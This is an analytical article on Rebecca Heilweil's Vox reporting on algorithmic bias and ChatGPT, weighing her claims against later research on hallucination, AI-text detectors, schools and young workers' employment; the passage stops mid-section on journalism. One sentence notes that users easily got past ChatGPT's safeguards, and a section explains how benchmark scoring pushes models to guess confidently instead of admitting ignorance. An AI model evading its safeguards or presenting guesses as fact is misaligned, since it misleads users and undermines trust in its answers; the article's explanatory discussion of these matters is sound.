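# Rebecca Heilweil's Vox coverage of ChatGPT and the generative AI boom, 2022–2023

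## Heilweil's reporting on AI before ChatGPT

Rebecca Heilweil is a technology journalist who worked at Recode, the technology section of the news site Vox, when the research company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the following weeks, she explained the chatbot to a general audience in two articles and a podcast interview, describing how such systems write, where they go wrong, and how they might affect schools, jobs and the law. Most people had not yet formed settled views on these subjects. By December 2026, there is enough evidence to check much of what she wrote.

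Before ChatGPT, Heilweil had spent about three years covering an older kind of artificial intelligence (AI), software that sorts and scores people, such as résumé screeners, credit models and facial recognition. An explainer she wrote in 2020 introduces most of the ideas a newcomer needs and shows which questions she was used to asking.

### Her beat at Recode, and afterwards

Recode had belonged to Vox Media since 2015 and came fully under the Vox name in May 2019. That December it started Open Sourced, a project on what technology companies do with data and algorithms. According to Nieman Lab's *As it settles into Vox, Recode is starting a new project* (2019), Heilweil joined to cover AI and algorithms, while Sara Morrison covered personal data and privacy. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, paid for the first year. Vox would not disclose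 the terms, but the articles included a statement that they were editorially independent. The firm and the newsroom had been discussing how to cover technology ethics in a more personal way since at least May 2019, so the firm probably had some part in the idea, if not in the articles.

The project's purpose partly explains the form of her work. Recode's editor, Samantha Oltman, told Nieman Lab that many people felt apathetic about technology because it seemed mysterious, and that success would mean giving them "a sense of empowerment." The staff asked readers to send in questions about the technology they were seeing, and planned three surveys over the year to find out whether the coverage helped people understand it. They also saw a weakness in this plan, since algorithms affect people differently by race, gender and income, but the questions would come mostly from Vox readers.

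AI was only part of Heilweil's job. Wisconsin Public Radio's contributor page, *Rebecca Heilweil* (WPR), listed her subjects as artificial intelligence, algorithms and automation. By December 2022, her Vox author's note, reproduced in Portside's reprint of *AI Is Finally Good at Stuff, and That's a Problem*, listed emerging technology, AI and the supply chain. In *FedScoop hires Heilweil as tech reporter*, Roush (2023) also cited her stories on NASA's social media policy for astronauts and the Biden administration's electric vehicle policy.

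That announcement came on 22 May 2023. Heilweil went to FedScoop, a trade publication about technology in the US federal government, to cover IT and technology policy at agencies including NASA and the Department of Transportation. Much of her work there turned out to be about AI. Her FedScoop author page, *Rebecca Heilweil*, lists stories on a public working group on generative AI at NIST, the US standards agency, and a White House session on AI with union leaders. Another story covered the Department of Homeland Security adding facial comparison and machine learning to its public inventory of AI uses.

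In September 2025, Fast Company hired Heilweil as a senior writer covering the technology industry, including AI, technology policy and commercial space. Roush (2025), in *Fast Company hires Heilweil as senior writer*, credited her with breaking stories at FedScoop about the government's interest in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and about the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. She is writing a history of the International Space Station, which Astra House plans to publish in 2027.

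### Three texts

Heilweil's Vox-era coverage of ChatGPT consists of only three texts. The first is Heilweil (2022), *AI Is Finally Good at Stuff, and That's a Problem*, a reported article that Vox published on 7 December, a week after ChatGPT's release. The second is an interview with Preet Bharara, the former US attorney, for his podcast *Stay Tuned in Brief*. The transcript from the show's producer, CAFE, is undated, but the episode can be placed between 15 and 20 December because the show notes cite a newspaper column of 15 December and CAFE listed the episode just before one of 20 December. The third is a question-and-answer explainer on generative AI from January 2023.

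Heilweil's Vox coverage of ChatGPT consists of two written pieces and an interview, all from within weeks of the release and before GPT-4, which followed in March 2023. Even that count slightly overstates her coverage, because the interview repeats much of the article.

Heilweil was one of several Vox writers who covered AI. Sara Morrison wrote the site's report on Microsoft's AI-powered Bing search engine in February 2023. Shirin Ghaffary wrote its March piece on the business case for generative AI, which the blogger Jonathan Low excerpted and credited to her in *The Reason Generative AI Could Actually Be Silicon Valley's Next Big Thing* (Low, 2023). Heilweil herself referred readers to her colleague Sigal Samuel's reporting on bias in an earlier OpenAI model. Readers would need to look at the work of all four, and probably others, to judge how Vox handled the boom.

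### How a computer learns to recognise a book

The 2020 explainer, *Why algorithms can be racist and sexist*, starts with the mundane example of training a computer to tell whether an object is a book. You record the texture, weight and dimensions of many objects and tell the computer which ones are books. The computer looks for patterns in the measurements that separate books from everything else. You then test and refine it repeatedly. If this goes well, the computer can use a new object's measurements to guess correctly whether it is a book.

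That is machine learning, in which people build a system by having it find patterns in examples, called training data, instead of writing its rules by hand. Nobody writes a rule about how heavy a book is, so the system can learn this only from the examples.

Heilweil noted that the computer will learn to recognize books only if someone classified the first batch correctly and the batch covered a good range of books. Extending her example shows why the range matters. If every book in the batch were a hardback, the computer might well learn "heavy and stiff" as the pattern. It would then do very well on a test made up of more hardbacks, but it would probably fail to recognize a thin paperback as a book. Because the test also contained only hardbacks, even a perfect score would not show whether the computer could recognize paperbacks.

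This is a nuisance with books, but Heilweil was concerned that companies and governments apply the same method to job applicants, borrowers and defendants, often with data that nobody had checked for completeness or balance. She contrasted this with formal studies, where researchers think about who is in the sample and other people review the results. Sometimes the data is whatever was readily available, such as the internet. She cited a study in which a system that learned from ordinary online text picked up prejudices against black people and women.

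### Amazon's résumé screener

Her main example of sexism learned from data was an Amazon recruiting tool. Citing Reuters, she wrote that the company built the tool to screen résumés, using ones it had collected over a decade, mostly from men. The tool learned to discriminate against women and also picked up proxies for gender, such as whether an applicant had gone to a women's college.

Deleting a box marked "sex" would not be enough to prevent gender bias, because many other details in a résumé are associated with gender, and a system that looks for patterns can use them as proxies. This can happen without a hostile programmer or any instruction to consider gender.

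The case is weaker evidence of harm than its fame suggests. Heilweil included Amazon's reply that it never used the tool, which was nonfunctional for several reasons. If that is right, the episode shows how a system can learn discrimination from a lopsided record, but not that any woman lost a job over it. Retellings tend to omit this qualification. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on hiring software, still lists the tool among major reported incidents, and its summary describes Amazon shutting the project down after the discrimination came to light, with no other reasons given. Amazon's algorithms for tracking contract delivery drivers, which are on the same list, look like a better example of actual harm to people. They often end drivers' work without a clear explanation, sometimes without allowing for traffic.

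Heilweil was popularising an argument with a long history. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Batya Friedman sorted bias in computer systems into three types in 1996: bias that already exists in society, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that emerges once people use a system. Amazon's screener is a clear example of pre-existing bias, which it copied from a record of who had applied. Academic work multiplied in the following decades, and in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica brought the subject to a wide audience with an investigation of software that American courts used to predict reoffending.

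### Accuracy, impact and Hu's objections

Heilweil took her definition of algorithmic bias from Nicol Turner-Lee, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Turner-Lee applies the term both to accuracy, when a system is right more often about some groups than others, and to impact, when it makes very different decisions for different groups.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 40 of the men and 10 of the women are good candidates by the company's own standard. A screener makes ten mistakes in each group, rejecting five good candidates and accepting five weak ones. It is 90 per cent accurate for both groups, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would pass it. But it puts forward 40 men and 10 women, and it rejects half of the good women compared with one in eight of the good men.

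Heilweil added that a check for bias against one group may miss bias against another. For example, a test that lumps all women together could hide that a tool works well enough for white women but badly for black women. Such checks also depend on the engineers knowing what bias looks like.

Companies usually answer that they use more representative data and audit their systems. Lily Hu, then a Harvard doctoral candidate in applied mathematics and philosophy, gave Heilweil two reasons to doubt that this is enough.

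One problem is that a company can only test on data it already has, while the system will make decisions about people who have not applied yet. Hu said "you don't have any guarantees" that fair results on an old dataset will carry over. That seems right, though a good audit is still evidence, and it is better evidence the more future applicants resemble past ones. Hu's point means that one audit can't certify a system as fair, which is a reason to test again after the system is in use.

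Her other objection is more fundamental, and no amount of data would resolve it. Unlike whether an object is a book, whether a prisoner deserves parole has no answer, or at least none that a dataset contains, because it depends on what people think the criminal justice system is for. An algorithm can estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. But using that estimate to decide parole means that someone has already decided that predicted reoffending is what should count, and the software makes that decision harder to see. Hu concluded that for many such systems, the question of how to build a "fair" one is close to nonsensical.

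That last step may be too quick, because a parole board that never sees a forecast still guesses about reoffending, and a bad guess can be worse than a decent estimate. But even the estimate is less reliable than it looks. Heilweil cited researchers at New York University and its AI Now Institute on "dirty data" in predictive policing. The records reflect whom the police chose to stop, along with prejudice and outright corruption, so a model trained on them partly predicts police behavior.

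She also borrowed an example from Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* in which the problem is the system's goal. A system told to judge "creditworthiness" in whatever way makes the most profit could end up recommending predatory loans, even if all its data is correct. People still argue over whether an algorithm "itself" can be biased or only its data, but Heilweil's practical point was that somebody chose the goal. She noted that men dominate the AI field and that white people are overrepresented in the American high-tech sector.

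The explainer mostly skips a comparison it needs, between the bias of algorithms and the bias of people. Heilweil granted at the start that humans are error-prone and biased too, and that this doesn't automatically make algorithms better. That is true, but it doesn't make them worse either. An employer would have to ask whether Amazon's recruiters were fairer than its screening tool, and she gave no evidence on that.

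### What she thought the law could do

People rarely know that an algorithm has assessed them, let alone how it assessed anyone else. Heilweil used the Apple Card to illustrate this. A husband and wife had applied for the credit card and received very different limits, and Turner-Lee thought the case drew so much attention because two people could, for once, compare their results. Regulators were still investigating when Heilweil wrote, and she cautioned that the details were unclear. New York's financial regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wanted companies to publish the demographic make-up of the data they use to train and check their systems, as a minimum standard of transparency.

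Heilweil thought new laws would probably be necessary. Bills then before legislators would have required companies, through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to check their systems for bias, or would have banned facial recognition in federally assisted public housing. Turner-Lee stressed that existing agencies need not wait for new laws. The FTC already polices deceptive business practices, and that authority might cover some AI tools. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was reportedly looking into at least two cases of algorithmic discrimination. Turner-Lee worried that technologists understood these systems very well while policymakers had "minimal understanding" or none.

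Heilweil ends with her own view. She saw no guarantee that companies would prevent discrimination unless the law made them, and concluded that it was up to the public to collectively push the government to rein in the technology. This ending is more political than one expects from an explainer, but it suits a project meant to make readers feel less powerless. It leaves open the hard question of which kind of bias the law should forbid. If Hu is right that some of these questions have no objective answer, lawmakers would first have to choose a definition, and the invented screener above would pass under one and fail under the other.

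### From sorting to generating

Almost every system in the 2020 explainer produces a short answer, such as whether something is a book, whether an applicant gets an interview, or what someone's credit limit should be. Generative AI also uses machine learning and depends on its training data, but it produces new text, images or other content in response to an instruction, and there is often no single right answer to check the output against.

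ChatGPT brought this technology to a mass audience. The chatbot answers typed requests by predicting likely text. OpenAI made it available free on the web and presented the release as a chance for the public to test the technology. It ran on GPT-3.5, an update of GPT-3, which had made headlines two years earlier for writing poems and playing roles. According to CJR's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023), the tool at first "seemed like little more than a toy", not obviously more sophisticated than Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after it made racist statements, or even Eliza, the first chatbot, from 1966. More than a million people had tried ChatGPT by the time Heilweil published her first article about it, a week after the release.

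## December 2022: how ChatGPT works, why it makes things up, and what it meant for schools

Heilweil's article of 7 December 2022 argued that AI had become good enough at writing to cause trouble. When she tried ChatGPT, it made jokes, wrote television episodes and debugged code, but it also got things wrong in the same assured tone. She called it a pretty good writer and "an even more confident bullshitter" in the text that Portside reprinted.

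Bharara asked her whether the "problem" in the headline was cheating at school or something broader. She meant something broader. According to CAFE's transcript, she answered that "we're in this kind of bullshitter era phase for AI", with systems that are convincing but far from perfect, and she doubted that society was prepared for them. She guessed that most American teachers weren't ready and that some had never heard of the chatbot.

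Her best evidence for this came from programmers. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had just banned answers from ChatGPT because they were very likely to be wrong. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*, from the same week, adds that the ban was temporary and that the answers typically looked as if they might be good. Their plausibility matters more than the error rate, because a site can cope with answers that are obviously wrong. When wrong answers look plausible, somebody who knows the subject has to check them, and ChatGPT can produce them in seconds.

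### Predicting the next word

Heilweil wrote that ChatGPT runs on a language model, "a prediction system that essentially guesses what it should write". She compared it to Smart Compose, the Google feature that offers to finish your sentence in an email. This is a good comparison for a newcomer, though it doesn't explain how the model guesses.

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose it is writing a Frog and Toad story about mortgage-backed securities, one of Heilweil's examples, and the text so far is "Frog and Toad sat by the". The model might give "pond" 55 per cent, "river" 20 per cent, "fire" 15 per cent and all other words the remaining 10 per cent. The program picks a word, usually with some randomness, so "river" would come up about one time in five. It adds that word to the text and calculates new probabilities for the next word. Repeating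 these steps can produce a whole story or an answer about mitochondria.

The probabilities come from training on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the word was "river" and the model gave it a 20 per cent probability, the error is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make "river" more likely in that context. If the probability rose to 30 per cent, the error would fall to about 1.20.

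After enough of this training, the model has learned grammar, style and many facts, since facts help it predict text. But the error measure depends only on which word came next in the document, not on whether the document was true.

### The training step she left out

A model with only this training continues text. If you type a question, it may well continue with more questions. Heilweil wrote that OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on examples of back-and-forth human conversation, citing the company's launch post. That is right, but OpenAI (2022) explained that its trainers wrote both sides of the conversations, playing the user and the assistant, and could look at suggestions from a model.

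The post goes on to describe training from human feedback, which her article omits. It works like this:

1. The chatbot produces several alternative answers to the same message, and trainers rank them.
2. OpenAI uses the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives higher scores to the answers people preferred. In the usual version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher one. A gap of 0 means 50 per cent, and a gap of 2 means about 88 per cent.
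3. OpenAI adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores, then repeats the process with new answers.

Lack of space probably wasn't why the ranking was left out, since *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, another explainer from ChatGPT's launch, covered it in a sentence. The ranking also helps explain behavior that internet text and sample conversations don't. For example, OpenAI attributed the chatbot's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. Heilweil had made a similar point about credit scores in 2020, when she wrote that somebody chooses the system's goal.

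Human feedback can make a model more or less accurate. OpenAI credited it with substantially reducing untruthful output compared with earlier models. But a trainer who doesn't know the answer to a question can only judge how good a reply looks, and the company admitted that this stage of training had "no source of truth". The sample conversations written by trainers could also teach the model to make things up. If a trainer answered a question with a date that wasn't in the model's earlier training data, the model learned to answer such questions with a date, whether or not it had the right one.

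The training was also supposed to make ChatGPT refuse harmful requests, but Heilweil reported that users could get around its safeguards without much difficulty.

### Does prediction explain the errors?

Heilweil thought the resemblance to Smart Compose explained why ChatGPT sounds confident without understanding much, and why it does better on a Shakespeare play than on something few people discuss. She told Bharara that it would probably write a reasonable essay on the Civil War but have more trouble with a symbol in a novel that hardly anyone has read.

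A simple case supports her. The training text repeats a famous poet's year of birth so often that the model gives that year nearly all the probability. An obscure poet may appear only once. A year is still the likely continuation after "was born in", so the model spreads its probability over several decades of plausible years, and the sentence reads equally well with any of them. The result is often a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents fluently, as if it were fact. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* quoted one from December 2022. Someone painting a Napoleonic Wars battle scene asked what color the Royal Marines' uniforms were, and ChatGPT recommended dark blue. They wore red, but blue is a plausible guess for a naval force.

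There is now a mathematical version of this argument. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. A model that can't tell someone's real birthday from the 364 wrong ones can't reliably write the real one either. Their basic result, for a model that has finished only the first stage of training, is:

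err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is how often the model misclassifies statements in a test where half are valid and half are errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. This ratio is tiny for birthdays. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. So if the model misclassifies 30 per cent of the test statements, at least about 60 per cent of its output on the subject will be false.

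Another of their results applies fairly directly to Heilweil's example of an obscure novel, and her observation about niche topics has held up very well. When facts follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a model should get at least roughly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times.

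The Smart Compose comparison has held up less well. In a passage headed "Not merely autocomplete", Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their result comes from fitting a model to a body of text, so it would apply equally to a system that wrote whole pages at once. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), traces the errors to next-word prediction. That is one way of fitting a model to text, so the accounts don't conflict, but the paper's is more exact.

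Other errors have nothing to do with rare facts. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models receive text in chunks called tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, one. The two models probably had similar training data, so the improvement came from R1's step-by-step reasoning.

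### Why models keep guessing

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Heilweil noticed that ChatGPT did this only sometimes, and told Bharara that it "is not humble". Kalai and colleagues blame this overconfidence on the tests that developers use to compare models.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer, a blank or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses half a point, guessing averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 points, and "I don't know" scores better. Guessing then raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above one in three. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes t the break-even chance, so a test meant to elicit answers only above 90 per cent confidence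 should deduct 9 points for a mistake. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's summary gives results for two of its models on a test of factual questions. The last two columns show the scores for those results under the two rules above.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with half-point penalty |
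|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −13.5 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | 9 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, o4-mini wins, despite making almost three times as many false statements.

This part of the argument is weaker than the mathematics of the first stage. The incentive to guess is real, but the paper doesn't show experimentally that models would hallucinate less if the main benchmarks changed their scoring, and OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Discouraging guesses also has a drawback. OpenAI had already said in 2022 that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

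By autumn 2026, the best models had become much better at declining to answer when they didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, which means that when it failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one about one time in 25.

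A different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, gave the most correct answers, at 68 per cent, and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the benchmark's description suggests, then Fable 5.1 got about 22 per cent wrong, or roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The questions are deliberately hard, so everyday error rates should be much lower. Still, "confident bullshitter" is a reasonable description of how one of the strongest models of 2026 handles questions it can't answer.

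### Conitzer's remark about rehashing

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Heilweil that the system would "probably rehash points that have often been made" on a topic, because it had in effect learned what people tend to say. He also thought it wrote clearly, if a bit generically.

This seems right as a description of ChatGPT's essays in December 2022. Conitzer didn't claim it was a limit on what language models could ever do, and it would have been wrong as one. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model couldn't have got this result by repeating what people usually say about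 the problem, because nobody had found the disproof.

Changes to the later stages of training probably explain the difference. In 2022, OpenAI rewarded answers that people liked. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and they reward the model for being right. This supplies the source of truth that ChatGPT's training lacked. A model can try many lines of reasoning, and training strengthens the ones that work, including some that no person wrote down. In its launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits advances in both reinforcement learning and pre-training, the first stage of learning from text, and says the model has already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI hasn't published its full training methods for its internal models, so it is uncertain exactly how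 much each stage contributed.

*Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which defines a "fact" as a statement that belongs to the source documents. On this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. Even the Erdős disproof would have counted as a hallucination if the source had been all the mathematics published before it. Checking matters because you need some test besides the text to tell a discovery from an invention. Such a test exists for a proof, but often not for the meaning of a symbol in an obscure novel.

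### Essays and exams

Heilweil's evidence about schoolwork is anecdotal and varies in quality. She opened the article with Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had asked his MBA students to see whether GPT could write an essay on a topic from his course. The essays were reasonable, though not worth an A, and passed a check by the anti-plagiarism software Turnitin. Heilweil wrote that this had happened a few weeks earlier, but ChatGPT was only one week old, so the class had probably used an earlier model.

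Kris Jordan, who taught computer science at the University of North Carolina, gave the chatbot his final exam, and it got a perfect grade, far above his students' median. This is the most impressive of Heilweil's examples because a real class had taken the same exam. But it was only one exam, in a subject with plenty of standard questions and answers online. The weakest example is a mock SAT, the American college admissions test, on which one Twitter user said ChatGPT had scored around the 52nd percentile.

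Together, they support her modest claim that the system could "already do extremely well at certain tasks", but they can't show how good it was at schoolwork in general. Heilweil also said that nobody knew how many students would use it, or whether teachers would find a way to catch them.

### Catching AI-written work

The Turnitin result makes sense because anti-plagiarism software looked for overlap with existing texts, and a language model mostly writes new sentences. Heilweil told Bharara that, "at least in the short term", such software "doesn't catch any of this".

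The short term lasted about four months, until Turnitin released an AI detector in April 2023. Detectors of this kind look for statistical signs of machine writing, such as a run of very predictable words, so they give teachers a probability but no matching source to show a student.

Turnitin said its detector would wrongly flag fewer than 1 per cent of human-written documents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays come from a chatbot, and the detector catches 85 of them. Even at a 1 per cent error rate, it would also flag 9 of the 900 human-written essays, so about one accusation in ten would be false. Vanderbilt University switched the tool off in August 2023, after calculating that a 1 per cent error rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had submitted the year before.

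Other detectors did far worse with students writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven of them on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors labelled 61 per cent of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary. Turnitin's detector wasn't among the seven, and both detectors and chatbots have changed since 2023, so these figures shouldn't be read as current error rates. But any detector that treats predictable writing as a sign of AI still puts students who write that way at a disadvantage.

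### Bans, calculators and learning

Heilweil was right that schools weren't ready. *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023) reports that ChatGPT reached a hundred million monthly users within two months. New York City's schools banned it in January 2023 and reversed the ban four months later.

In September 2026, Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* reported that the two largest US school districts had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's new ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

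Heilweil's article ends on a more relaxed note, with Phillip Dawson, who studies exam cheating at Deakin University in Australia. His eighth-grade maths teacher told him not to rely on a calculator because he wouldn't always have one in his pocket. "We all know how that turned out", he said. Heilweil returned to the calculator comparison with Bharara, saying that people may have become worse at mental arithmetic but mathematics hasn't gone away. She said that handing writing over to a machine might leave more room for creativity or might make things worse.

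The comparison with calculators is only partly convincing. A calculator is reliable, and the student usually still has to decide what to calculate. ChatGPT might get the answer wrong, and it could do the whole assignment, including the thinking the teacher wanted the student to do.

Later research gives some support to this distinction. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) described a Stanford review in which students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. The reviewers went through 1,686 papers and found only 52 that could test cause and effect, which is little evidence for either a district-wide ban or a chatbot in every classroom.

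## Her predictions about jobs, journalism and AI therapy

After they discussed schoolwork, Bharara, a lawyer himself, asked Heilweil whether AI could replace lawyers who draft contracts. She saw "a reasonable chance that a lot of that becomes automated", leaving the lawyer to look over a draft for mistakes and nuances, but called this "just my own personal look at it".

She had run one small test earlier that day, asking ChatGPT to write a public records request, the letter a journalist sends to get documents from a government agency. In CAFE's transcript she calls the result pretty good and suspects the same is true wherever people do "form-based writing". But a records request is an easy case, because these letters are much alike and a badly worded one usually causes only a delay. A mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute years later, so a lawyer has to check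 the draft carefully, which can take up much of the time ChatGPT saved.

### Tasks, jobs and travel agents

Her written coverage claimed more broadly that AI would take over tasks before whole jobs. Her examples were form emails, simple contracts, basic code and copy editing. People can still lose their jobs this way. If AI does a third of everyone's work in an office of 30, 20 people can do the rest, even though AI can't do any of the 30 jobs in full.

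Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, offered her a comparison with travel agents, who survived online booking in smaller numbers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 of them in 2000 and fewer than 70,000 in 2019. Those figures leave out the self-employed, and many agents became independent contractors, so the real fall was probably smaller. Airlines also stopped paying agents standard commissions around 2002. Still, the comparison describes well what can happen to an occupation, though it's less useful as a forecast because automation sometimes increases employment.

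The effect on jobs depends on how much more work customers buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose a firm writes 1,000 contracts a year at 10 hours each, which takes five lawyers working 2,000 hours each. AI drafting cuts the time to 6 hours per contract. If clients still want 1,000 contracts, the firm needs only three lawyers. If the lower price brings in two-thirds more contracts, it needs all five again, and if demand grows more than that, it has to hire.

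Economists measure this response as the elasticity of demand, ε, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the price falls in line with the hours per contract, h, and ε is constant, then:

employment ∝ h^(1 − ε)

The firm needs about 3.9 lawyers if ε is 0.5 and about 6.5 if ε is 1.5. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), describes the same two opposing forces across the whole economy, with an uncertain net effect.

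Travel agents did badly even though people travelled more. Online booking let customers do the simple part themselves, so much of the extra demand never reached an agent. The same could happen to lawyers if clients start drafting their own contracts with a chatbot.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on employment since 2022 comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed the tasks are to automation by language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three.

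Their headline figure of 19 per cent comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives about 0.81. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6 per cent, and it grew by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

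The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is a better substitute for knowledge that people can write down and teach than for knowledge gained from experience. That fits Heilweil's examples, since firms often give beginners simple contracts and basic code. It also raises a problem with her idea that lawyers will check contracts instead of writing them, because lawyers learn what to check for partly by drafting.

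The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new results, adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the researchers set them up.

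US government records are consistent with this. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries within states and found that, after statistical adjustment, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately, which somewhat weakens the case that AI was the cause, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot by early 2023.

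In France, hiring has changed more than total employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied young people's permanent contracts in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But the number of these contracts that ended also fell, by 23 and 6 per cent respectively. When fewer people leave, a firm can hire less without shrinking, which makes it harder for newcomers to find work but leaves existing staff fairly secure. Total employment at firms that reported heavy AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

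Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer a rival explanation in *The Broken Ladder*. The jobs most exposed to AI are often the ones that moved to remote work after the pandemic, and firms may hire fewer beginners when there is nobody in the office to train them. The study covers 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict the fall in junior hiring on their own. When the study includes both, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect largely disappears, as HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also control for remote work, partly with Lambert and Schindler's data, but their gap persists, and nobody has yet reconciled the two results.

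The evidence from Canada is also mixed. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' report on the study, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). In Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, almost 90 per cent of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment.

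Researchers at the Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in occupations exposed to AI had more trouble finding work, though workers in those occupations lost or left their jobs about as often as others. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't prove AI alone is the cause.

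Heilweil's claim that AI would take over tasks before jobs looks right so far. Her warning that firms would then need fewer people is plausible for beginners in occupations exposed to AI, but remote work could explain much of the pattern. She also didn't foresee that AI's effect, if there is one, would fall so heavily on people who hadn't been hired yet.

### Drafting a story and finding one

Journalism is among the most exposed occupations in the French study. When Bharara asked whether ChatGPT could replace local reporting, Heilweil distinguished writing a story from finding out something new. She said the best journalism finds out something new, and a system trained on the internet probably couldn't produce a story that wasn't already there. She offered "an optimistic take" in which local journalists would do more original reporting and have AI write it up.

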